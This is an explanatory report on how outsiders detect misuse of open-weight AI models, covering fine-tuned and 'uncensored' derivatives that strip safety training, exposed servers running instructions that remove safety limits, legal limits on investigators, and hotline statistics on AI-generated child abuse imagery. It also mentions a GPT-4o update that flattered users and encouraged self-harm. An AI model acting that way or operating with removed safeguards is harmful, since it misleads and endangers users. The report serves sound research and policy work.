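# How Outsiders Discover Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models

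## Why developers cannot see how open-weight models are used

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training, and they need only some standard software to make a working system. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. Some open-weight models write text and code, while others generate images or video. Most of these releases are not fully open source, because they leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

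People misuse both closed and open-weight models for fraud, malicious software, non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent) and AI CSAM (child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with generative AI). A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a business partner controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can look at its own traffic. The developer of an open-weight model, meaning the organisation that trained and released it, receives no record of what happens after the download. Harmful use of open-weight models therefore comes to light mainly through outside investigators: hotlines that take reports of illegal images, security firms, academics, journalists and the police.

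### What a closed provider sees

Software usually reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that sends each request (the prompt) to the provider's servers and returns the model's answer. The provider can keep a copy of both. According to OpenAI's documentation for API customers, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of classifiers, programs that sort content into likely harmful and likely harmless. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm. It also holds account details, usage statistics and billing information. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

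With such records, a moderator can see that one account sent a series of suspicious requests, read them, check who pays for the account and close it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer identity checks, misuse monitoring and enforcement of usage rules among the things that control of an API makes possible. Cases from closed systems do reach the public. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) opens by reporting that someone had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

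Monitoring of closed models also has gaps. Business customers with confidential material can apply to OpenAI for Zero Data Retention, under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Automated checks still run on each request separately, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may show only across several interactions. It proposes an automated system that compares related requests and tells OpenAI only the category and severity of whatever it flags. Anthropic instead made 30 days of retention a condition for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). As an exception to its privacy settings, OpenAI scans uploaded images for suspected child abuse and keeps what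 it finds for human review, because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

Tse and colleagues call the closed provider's view of how its model is finally used "narrow" even in ordinary conditions. When a company buys access to the model and builds a product on it, that company stands between the provider and the product's users.

### What the download takes away

Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the model can run without an internet connection, and prompts and answers can stay on that machine. The developer has no account to suspend or payment to trace. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the properties that set open-weight models apart: wider access, easier customisation, local operation, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor or moderate use.

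Withdrawing an open-weight model does not stop its use, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the website Hugging Face. A developer can publish a corrected version but, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

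Developers also lose control of safeguards outside the model. Closed providers commonly place filters before and after the model to catch harmful requests and answers. A developer can ship a filter with open weights, but users can leave it switched off. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in joint guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that provider-run safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once an organisation holds the weights.

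Private use is not in itself suspicious. Tse and colleagues count local operation among the benefits of open weights because it lets an organisation keep sensitive data on its own premises. The developer cannot see a clinic using a model this way or a fraudster running one on a laptop, so it cannot tell them apart.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and uncensored models

Much of the misuse involves altered copies of the models. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a study of open-weight video generators, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) regard fine-tuned derivatives, more than the original models, as a major contributor to misuse.

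Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it produces. The released model that someone fine-tunes is called the base model. A law firm might fine-tune a base model on contracts, and a linguist might fine-tune one on a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which commonly used, harmless datasets had that effect.

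Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheap. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and full fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, stored as two thin matrices B and A, so that the adapted model computes with W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 entries, less than one per cent as many. The result is a small add-on file that is easy to share but works only with its base model. People make LoRA files for image generators to reproduce a drawing style, an object or a particular person's face. Civitai, a website for sharing image and video models, reported that 446,000 LoRA files were trained through its site in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

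An uncensored model is a language model that does not refuse harmful requests, either because someone removed its safeguards or because its maker never added any. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Removing them has recently become easier. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes tools that let an ordinary person with a laptop do it, which once took a specialist, and Hugging Face lists thousands of the resulting models. These models also have defensible uses. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, says that police may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

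### The supply chain and its records

Several other parties usually stand between the developer and a victim. Kamachee and colleagues describe them as a supply chain. The developer publishes weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people download models, add-on files and datasets. A modifier alters a model from the hub and often uploads the new version, which others may modify further. Someone else builds an app on one of these versions for users. A user with some technical skill can skip the app and download a model directly.

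A developer knows more than anyone else about its model before release, including the training data, safety tests and licence terms, and chooses how much of this to publish. It tends to publish little about what happens after release. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language-model families and six image and video generators, and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's origin or the models derived from it.

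A model hub has download counts, uploaders' descriptions of their files, and search results that outsiders can tally. Hugging Face's download counts are public, and Casper and colleagues used them to choose ten language-model families. Download counts are a poor guide to use, since one downloaded copy can run an app with thousands of customers and another can go unopened. The hub can also remove a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though it does not delete existing copies.

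Whoever modifies a model knows what went into the new version but might not describe it on the hub's page. Tse and colleagues report that the original model's use restrictions can go missing when people upload derivatives. Files may also change hands several times and cross borders, and Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient confirm that a file matches the one its maker published, and advise treating an unsigned model as an open risk.

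Much like a closed provider, an app's operator can record accounts, payments, prompts and outputs. It also knows the backend model, which produces the app's answers, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. Customers often know neither, and the model's developer receives no information about either. Outsiders can still measure visits to the operator's website. The research firm Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that the websites of 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

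When someone runs a model at home, any record of its use stays with them, perhaps as a saved history of prompts and a folder of outputs. Police may recover these if they seize the computer. Otherwise, outsiders learn of the use when the user posts an image, sends it to the person it depicts, or boasts in a chat room. Some people also leave a home or company server open to the internet by mistake, and strangers can then find out what it runs.

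### Four grades of evidence

These records support claims of very different strength. They fall into four grades, according to how close the evidence comes to an actual harm.

1. A model suited to misuse is available. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often accompany models for sexual deepfakes and found over 29,000 models, with the warning that such a word in a name is no clear sign of what the model is for.

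2. Someone has deployed the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by a security research group together with the internet-scanning company Censys, identified at least 201 exposed servers with standard instructions that removed a model's safety limits. That figure is a lower bound, a count that the true number cannot be below but may far exceed, because the researchers could read only those instructions that the servers disclosed. The scan could not establish what anyone did with these machines.

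3. Someone is using the model harmfully, before witnesses or by their own account. WXXI News relays a finding of the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have consulted an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack in the United States. This is weak evidence for its grade, since it rests on the person's word.

4. Someone has identified an illegal output or a victim. Kamachee and colleagues recall that in early 2025 police made dozens of arrests in connection with an international online community, hundreds of members strong, that was devoted to AI CSAM.

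Researchers often have to use weaker evidence to estimate what stronger evidence would show. Kamachee and colleagues compared video models by how often they appeared in searches for sexual content. They assumed that a model's popularity for such content in general is an informative proxy for its use against real people. The assumption, which they state openly, is plausible, but much sexual content is lawful and search totals don't identify victims.

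The grades do not measure attribution, which means identifying the model that produced an output or runs behind a service. A hotline analyst may have a clearly illegal image without knowing which model generated it, and a researcher who scans exposed servers may learn a model's exact name without finding evidence of any crime.

### What "discovered only by third parties" means

Misuse counts as discovered only by third parties, meaning anyone other than the developer, if the developer published no earlier report of it. This test uses publications and their dates because people mostly cannot check what the developer knew privately.

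A statement counts as a report of misuse only if it describes misuse that took place. The licence of Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator from Stability AI, forbids non-consensual intimate imagery, and NVIDIA's report on its Cosmos models describes tests for sexual content and child abuse material. These documents show that the developers foresaw the problem, but they don't record any cases of it.

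A developer that says nothing about misuse may still know about it. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, list several indirect ways to learn about misuse after release. A developer can study abuse of comparable closed systems, monitor altered versions that people host publicly, and join schemes for sharing warnings and incidents. According to the framework, these techniques "do not close the visibility gap", though they can reveal whole classes of misuse. A developer can also observe how a model is used before releasing its weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights last.

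Developers sometimes know more about their models than they publish. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to the developers of ten video-model families and received one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered sexual material out of the training data and tested the model's capacity to produce it. The researchers had found neither step in the published documentation. The other nine developers did not reply, so it is unclear whether they had also taken unpublished steps.

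The label is also provisional because Kamachee and colleagues read only reports available in English, although some of the developers work in countries with another main language. A case credited to outsiders would lose the label if an earlier report turned up in Chinese.

### Two hard cases

A customer may rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of downloading it. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers open-weight and closed models from many developers. AWS says in its documentation that it copies each developer's software into accounts that its own staff operate, and that the developers have no access to the logs, customers' prompts or the models' answers. AWS itself may run automated abuse detection and, in certain limited circumstances, store or review a model's inputs and outputs, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. How much it retains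 depends partly on the customer. AWS's *Data retention* describes a no-retention setting that customers can choose.

If AWS found misuse of an open-weight model it rents out and published the case first, this would be a third-party discovery, because AWS did not train the model. AWS has much of what a closed provider has, but the definition concerns what the developer has reported, and here the developer sees as little as it would after a download. The developer of a closed model on Bedrock can be in the same position, so control of the servers matters more here than whether the weights are public. AWS also describes a mode, compulsory for certain models, that allows it to retain customers' data and share them with the model's developer. A developer that receives such data could detect the misuse and report it first, and the case would then no longer be a third-party discovery. The same applies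 to a developer that rents out its own open-weight model from its own servers.

The other hard case is a criminal service that passes for an independent uncensored model but secretly runs on a closed one. Investigators traced one such chatbot to Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The requests reach the closed developer's systems under the operator's account. Closed developers have reported criminals on their platforms, and SentinelLABS mentions spam, phishing and disinformation campaigns among the uses they have disclosed. If the developer publishes such a case first, outsiders did not discover it alone. A case that an outsider publishes first fits the definition, but it should not be counted as open-weight misuse because the model is closed.

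Having the logs does not guarantee that a developer will prevent misuse either. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok's image-editing feature, a closed system, were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of a wave of abuse that began in late December 2025. Because closed models are misused too, an investigator who finds a criminal chatbot has to identify the model behind it before reporting the case as misuse of an open-weight model. Until then, the chatbot is evidence only that someone is misusing some model, and nobody can tell which developer's earlier reports to check.

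## What outside investigators may lawfully do

An investigator may have to break the law to identify the model behind a criminal chatbot, or to prove that an image generator produces abuse imagery. The police have legal powers for some of this work. Academics, journalists and security firms mostly lack them, so they have to work out what they may lawfully view, keep, prompt and buy before they start a search. The law is strictest on child sexual abuse imagery, where simply having a file can be an offence.

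### Possessing and making abuse imagery

Most countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse images, and few exempt researchers. The European Union's 2011 directive on the subject allows but does not require member states to provide a defence for scientific purposes. A broad exemption would be risky, because each new copy prolongs the harm to the child in the picture and an offender could claim to be doing research.

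AI-generated child sexual abuse images are no safer for investigators to handle than real ones. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated images of this kind is already illegal in the UK, and that they often feature real children. An investigator usually cannot tell from the image alone whether it shows a real child.

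The law of England and Wales treats possession and making as separate offences. A person charged with possession can plead a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court heard the appeal of a university lecturer who said he had downloaded images for research. The judges accepted that research could be a legitimate reason, but only for a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding the material, and they advised courts to be sceptical of such claims.

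That defence does not cover making an image. The courts treat deliberate downloading as making, and prompting a model until it produces an illegal image is also making one. The defence to a charge of making is narrower, because the accused must prove that the act was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. A researcher can plead this defence too, but only after being charged, and no university ethics committee can promise that it will succeed.

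The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that runs a hotline for reports of abuse imagery, works under the same defence with firmer backing. Since 2004, a memorandum of understanding between prosecutors and chief police officers has set out how they apply the defence to people who handle illegal images in order to report or remove them, and it recognises the IWF's role in receiving reports. Since 2014, the IWF's analysts have also searched for material themselves. *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), by the campaign group CARE, calls the IWF "one of the few organisations licenced to search" for the material, though "licensed" describes the arrangement loosely. An academic department that copied the IWF's methods would not have the same assurance.

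These rules prevent most outsiders from making some findings. An academic cannot download a sample of images from an offenders' forum and count how many are AI-generated, or keep a collection for other researchers to re-examine. Figures on such imagery therefore come from a few hotlines and police forces, and outsiders can do little to check them.

### Hash matching and referral

Researchers without this backing can still search for known images through hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known illegal files, without anyone having to view the file. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint. A perceptual hash gives similar images similar fingerprints, so it also catches copies that someone has resized or compressed. Software reports a match when the distance between two perceptual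 hashes falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false matches.

Officers at the British border can scan a phone for files that match those in a database kept by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The database holds millions of files from police investigations. According to the UK government, the scan takes about 15 seconds, and the officer receives an alert without seeing any image. The scan cannot detect illegal material that is absent from the database.

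Hash matching can find known abuse images in a model's training data, as researchers did in an audit of one large training set, but it cannot find a newly generated image until an analyst has examined it and added its hash to a list. For new images, researchers have to send a web address or other pointer to the police or an authorised hotline, preferably without opening or copying the file, and wait for an analyst to confirm what it shows. Referral makes a study possible, but the study's pace then depends on the hotline's workload. It also makes it hard for researchers to measure how many illegal images their own screening missed, because someone would have to view the files that the screening did not flag.

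### The UK's power to authorise testing

Neither method shows whether a model can produce abuse imagery. Testing this directly means prompting the model for such imagery, which risks committing the offence. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this, and that developers could not identify when safeguards failed. It responded with an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill.

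Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and section 111 came into force on 29 June under the Act's commencement rules. The section alone does not protect testers. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft of the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise the particular tester. Ministers do not appear to have made the regulations by early October 2026.

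According to the memorandum, the minister could attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. Breaking a condition could become a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament would not vote on individual authorisations because, the UK government said, new ones need to be issued promptly. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The Act does not exclude universities or newspapers, but it does not entitle them to authorisation either.

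The Act covers tests of whether a technology can produce prohibited material and investigations of whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. An authorised charity could therefore examine an altered open-weight model that had been circulating for years, although news coverage presented the measure mainly as a check on models before release. The listed offences include extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images of adults, as well as child abuse offences. The Act separately creates an offence of possessing a model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, which is not yet in force and has its own defence for people investigating crime.

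Testing under the scheme is voluntary for developers. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules*, Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, also welcomed the reform as a step that could help make products safe before their release. Compulsory testing would cover developers who prefer not to know what their models can do, but not people who alter a model at home after its release. Outsiders would still have to find those altered versions before they could test them.

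Even a successful test would show only that a model is suited to misuse, not that anyone has misused it. Until authorisations for such tests exist, most outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence they can gather lawfully, such as whether a model produces sexual images of adults or how its uploader advertises it. They can use this evidence to identify suspicious models, but not to establish whether a particular one produces child abuse imagery.

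### The position in the United States

US federal law has long had no general research exemption for child sexual abuse material, and no equivalent of the British testing power. It offers a narrow defence to a possession charge if the accused had fewer than three images and promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without keeping copies or showing them to anyone else. This protects someone who stumbles on an image, but is of little use to a tester who sets out to produce a hundred images and record how often a model complies.

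American law is less uniform than British law on images that depict no real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly virtual material because it violated the right to free speech. Congress responded in 2003 with new provisions on images indistinguishable from real ones and on obscene depictions of children. Testers can't safely rely on the distinction between real and virtual children, because nobody can know in advance whether a model will reproduce a real child's face from its training data.

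American researchers send suspected child sexual abuse material to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearing house to which online companies must report it. Without some understanding with prosecutors, a US laboratory could not publish the kind of direct test that an authorised British charity might one day carry out.

### Reading a server and prompting it

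Whether an investigator may lawfully use an exposed server depends mainly on whether they have permission. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids access "without authorization".

A server that sends any visitor a list of its models, or its standing instructions, is disclosing information much as a public website does. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. An appeals court later drew on that comparison when it found that collecting data from public web pages probably did not break the American law. Guessing a password or using a leaked one carries more risk than reading what the server sends to everyone, because the investigator is going through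 a closed gate.

Sending a prompt goes further than reading. It makes the server run the model, which uses the owner's electricity and generates new output. An owner who forgot to set a password has not obviously invited strangers to do this, and the investigator can usually tell that the exposure was a mistake. The courts have given little guidance on prompts to an unprotected model. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but this is a policy and does not prevent a private lawsuit. The British act has long lacked a specific defence for security research. A prompt to an image model could also produce an illegal image. The UK's planned testing defence would not cover the intrusion, because computer misuse is not on its list of offences.

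An investigator who only reads data from servers, without prompting their models, can count the servers, record the models' names and quote any instructions the servers disclose. SentinelLABS's count of exposed servers is one such finding. Nobody can confirm without prompting a model that it complies with harmful requests, or that it matches the name listed on the server.

### Buying access to a criminal service

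Companies that sell chatbot subscriptions invite their customers to send prompts, so unauthorised access is less of a problem for investigators who subscribe. Breaking the seller's terms is also unlikely to be a crime in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to open false accounts to test websites for discrimination, and a federal court concluded that violating a site's terms of service did not by itself breach the computer-crime law.

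Paying the seller funds a criminal business, and if the seller is under sanctions, the buyer can be penalised even without knowing it. The Justice Department's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data from Illicit Sources* (2020) advises security firms to involve lawyers, write rules of engagement before they start, keep records, and build a relationship with the FBI. It also says that using an invented identity is much less risky than using a real person's identity without their consent. Journalists who use false names cannot get the official authorisation that can let undercover police do things that would otherwise be criminal.

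Legality also depends on what the investigator asks for. A sample phishing email is generally lawful to hold if nobody sends it. Material useful to terrorists can be illegal to possess in the UK, although the law there has explicitly accepted journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses since 2019. Buying child abuse imagery is never legally safe, because the buyer would receive illegal files.

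Investigators who decide against buying must rely on advertisements, customer reviews and whatever free access the seller offers. They can show that someone claims to sell a criminal chatbot, but may be unable to establish whether it works or which model it uses. Those who want to buy must first wait for legal review, and the seller may close the service before it is finished.

### Protecting staff and victims

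Viewing abuse imagery can harm investigators even when the law permits it. The UK's plans for testing include a group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal content and support researchers who find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). Employers of analysts and content moderators commonly limit viewing hours, provide counselling, and show material small, blurred or in greyscale, with the sound off. Staff who enter criminal forums also need separate devices and identities, because members who identify them may retaliate.

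These precautions slow the work, and a small research team may not have the resources for them. Hash matching helps because software can handle known files before a person sees any. It doesn't work on new AI-generated images, so analysts have to view more material as the number of those images grows.

Victims need protection from the investigation itself. The UK government reports that the IWF found an anonymous web page with links to models adapted to depict 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. An investigator who copied that list into a spreadsheet, or asked colleagues to match the names with faces, would spread the victims' identities further. English law gives victims of sexual offences lifelong anonymity in published reports. A study can usually report how many people were affected without keeping their names, although this makes it harder to check whether two studies counted the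 same victims.

### Publishing without advertising

A report that names an abusive model, links to it and quotes its price could bring it customers. Careful publishers therefore leave out names, addresses, working prompts and recognisable screenshots, and describe their search methods only in general terms. For example, the UK government's factsheet says that in March 2023 the IWF discovered a guide to making abuse imagery with "one particular mainstream AI image generation model", but names neither the model nor the forums where offenders shared the guide.

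Such caution protects the public but weakens the finding as evidence. A reader of the factsheet cannot tell whose model the guide concerned, whether its developer had already reported the problem, or whether a later study describes the same guide. Investigators can often name a widely used base model safely, because its name does not lead readers to an abusive version, and the developer then learns that the finding concerns its product. An investigator can also keep an exact record of the abusive version and share it privately with the police, the model hub or vetted researchers. Reporting a file to the hub early can get it removed before publication draws attention to it, but the police may ask the investigator to wait while they collect evidence, which can delay publication by months.

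## How hotlines find AI-generated child abuse imagery

Most published statistics on AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that published its first study of the subject in October 2023 and has added figures every year since. The figures are hard to compare because the IWF has looked in different places and counted different things, and because its analysts now struggle to tell synthetic images from photographs.

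### From a report to a graded image

Members of the public and partner organisations send reports to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) hotline. The first reports of AI-generated imagery, in 2023, came mostly from the public, according to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), and analysts then searched for more. They are allowed to search the open web and the dark web, which people reach with anonymising software. Peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most material behind a paywall are outside the IWF's remit, and the police handle them.

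Reports and searches can lead hotlines to different parts of the internet. The IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* counts 74 reports of AI-generated abuse imagery between April and September 2024, 73 of which concerned the open web. By contrast, the charity's two detailed studies each covered a month on a dark web forum.

An analyst who opens a reported page decides which UK law, if any, each image breaks. An image that could pass for a photograph falls under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers "pseudo-photographs" as well as real photographs. A cartoon, drawing or obviously computer-made picture may fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 as a "prohibited image". The IWF works to get realistic images removed and adds their web addresses and hashes to its lists. It keeps a separate list for non-photographic images.

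The analyst then grades realistic images by severity, using the UK Sentencing Council's categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers all other indecent images.

In these statistics, a confirmed report generally corresponds to a web page and, according to IT-Online (2025), each page can contain several images or videos. In 2025, 491 reports yielded 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, an average of about 16 per report.

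### Telling a synthetic image from a photograph

In early 2023, analysts could recognise AI images by their mistakes, such as misaligned backgrounds and body parts that were missing or out of proportion. They also looked for an overly polished finish. By 2025, a polished finish was no longer a reliable sign, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, because some synthetic images were as grainy and poorly lit as ordinary snapshots. Videos with several people still contain errors, mostly in the background figures.

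Analysts can also recognise the victim. Images of some children have circulated for years, and analysts know their faces and the recorded abuse. If a new image puts one of these children in a scene that never happened, the analyst can conclude that it is synthetic. The IWF's chief executive writes in the foreword to *Harm without limits* (2026) that this is often the only way her experts can tell. This method doesn't help with an invented child, or with a real one whom the analysts have never seen. The analyst must also be sure that an unfamiliar image is not a genuine photograph that has only now surfaced.

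If police mistake a photograph of real abuse for a synthetic image, they may fail to look for a child who needs rescuing. The opposite mistake may lead them to spend time searching for a child who does not exist. Some images are partly real. Analysts have seen forum users discuss using AI to alter faces in photographs of actual abuse so that nobody can identify the people in them.

The IWF uses a narrower rule for its statistics. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata, the information stored with a file, indicates this. Metadata can sometimes also show which model made an image, but users can remove it. The IWF acknowledges that its AI totals may be too low, because analysts increasingly assess synthetic images as photographs. The IWF does not explain how analysts record an image they know is synthetic only because they recognise the child.

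### Two months on the dark web

The October 2023 study covered one month on a single dark web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Analysts set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly not criminal, and assessed the remaining 11,108. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing them, or about 28 seconds per image.

Analysts judged 2,978 of the 20,254 AI images counted on an abuse forum, or about 15%, to be criminal. Of these, 2,562 were realistic and 416 were non-photographic prohibited images. The IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* puts 564 of the realistic images in the gravest category.

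The study showed that a large amount of illegal AI imagery existed, but its figures do not show how much exists across the internet, because the forum was dedicated to child abuse material. The IWF excluded the study from its regular 2023 count of 51 reports, 42 for realistic imagery and nine for prohibited images.

IWF analysts reviewed a dark web forum again from 9 March to 7 April 2024 for *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024). They found 3,512 criminal images and videos, about 18% more than in 2023. The IWF considered 90% of the images realistic enough to fall under the same law as photographs, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a summary by YJLC, a British legal centre for young people. If that percentage refers to the criminal images, the comparable figure for 2023 was 86%.

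Users seem to have posted fewer AI images in total during the second study. The technology site MSPoweruser's *UK anti-child porn organization reports surge in porn AI deepfakes* (2024) gives a figure of just over 12,000, which would mean the criminal share had nearly doubled, to almost 30%. But two separate months cannot establish a trend, since a few prolific members could change either number.

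The second review also found nine deepfake videos. Deepfakes typically use software to put one person's face on another's body. Fully synthetic video was still crude. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said his organisation had yet to see a realistic example, according to Citi Newsroom.

### The 2025 figures

The 2025 figures come from a full year of the hotline's work, so they do not continue the series from the forum studies, but they can be compared with the hotline's 2024 figures. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 AI images and videos for both years combined. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves 7,007 for 2024.

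| Realistic AI imagery | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

The number of AI CSAM videos rose sharply, while the number of still images fell by about a third and the combined total rose by 14%. The IWF's publicity has stressed the videos, though its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) also reports the combined rise. Analysts told the IWF that people who make this material may have moved from stills to video as several open video models came out during 2025, but the charity does not record such changes. Its totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports.

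AI imagery remained a small part of the hotline's work. It made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025, and fewer than 0.2% of the year's 312,030 confirmed reports involved realistic AI material. Both shares are too low because analysts could not recognise every synthetic image.

The IWF's January release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), gives a total of 3,440 videos, with 2,230 in Category A and 1,020 in Category B, while the March report gives 3,443, 2,233 and 1,027. The January release does not explain its figures, but rounding the March figures down to the nearest ten would produce all three. The release also gives the exact Category A figure, 2,233, in another passage, which suggests that the IWF already had the final counts and did not find three more videos later.

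Those three videos change the percentage rise from 26,362% to 26,385%, because the 2024 count was only 13. If analysts had found one more page with 13 AI videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 13,100%, even with the same 2025 count.

The base also seems to exclude some videos that the IWF knew about. According to The Japan Times (2025), the hotline counted two AI videos in the first half of 2024. The forum review in those same months found nine deepfakes, so the hotline's count evidently left out most or all of them. The absolute numbers are more informative. On average, analysts recorded about one AI video a month in 2024 and more than nine a day in 2025, a change too large to be explained by rounding or one missed page.

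### Severity

Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos from 2025 in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF concludes that people are using AI to create more violent content. This is plausible because software can depict acts that an offender has no opportunity to commit or film.

The share of videos in Category A was not steady at 65% over the year, however. The Japan Times reports that 1,006 of 1,286 AI videos (78%) were in Category A in the first half of 2025. If the IWF has not revised those counts, the share for the second half was about 57%. All the videos came from at most 491 reports, so a few large collections could have changed the overall share considerably.

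The difference is less clear for still images. About 23% of AI stills were in Category A, compared with 15% of other stills, but AI stills were also more often in the least severe category (64% compared with 50%). The AI videos that analysts found were more severe overall than the other videos they found, but this evidence can't establish whether the same is true of videos that people make and keep private.

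### The first half of 2026

The IWF (2026) has since announced that it found more AI abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which relays The Guardian's coverage, puts the count at 6,310. Its 40% figure is based on a 2025 total of "over 4,500". The IWF's annual data give 4,586, which makes the rise about 38%.

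These figures cover only still images, so they do not show whether the number of videos has kept growing. They suggest that the fall in stills in 2025 was temporary, since analysts found almost as many in half a year as in all of 2024.

Children also report images of themselves through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. By the end of June, 268 of the reports it acted on involved confirmed abuse imagery and a suspected fake, according to ESCB (2026), a British child-safeguarding board. These reports are strong evidence of harm because they come from the person harmed, but they are weak evidence that AI was used. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of the images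 may have been made with other editing tools.

### Models shared on a forum

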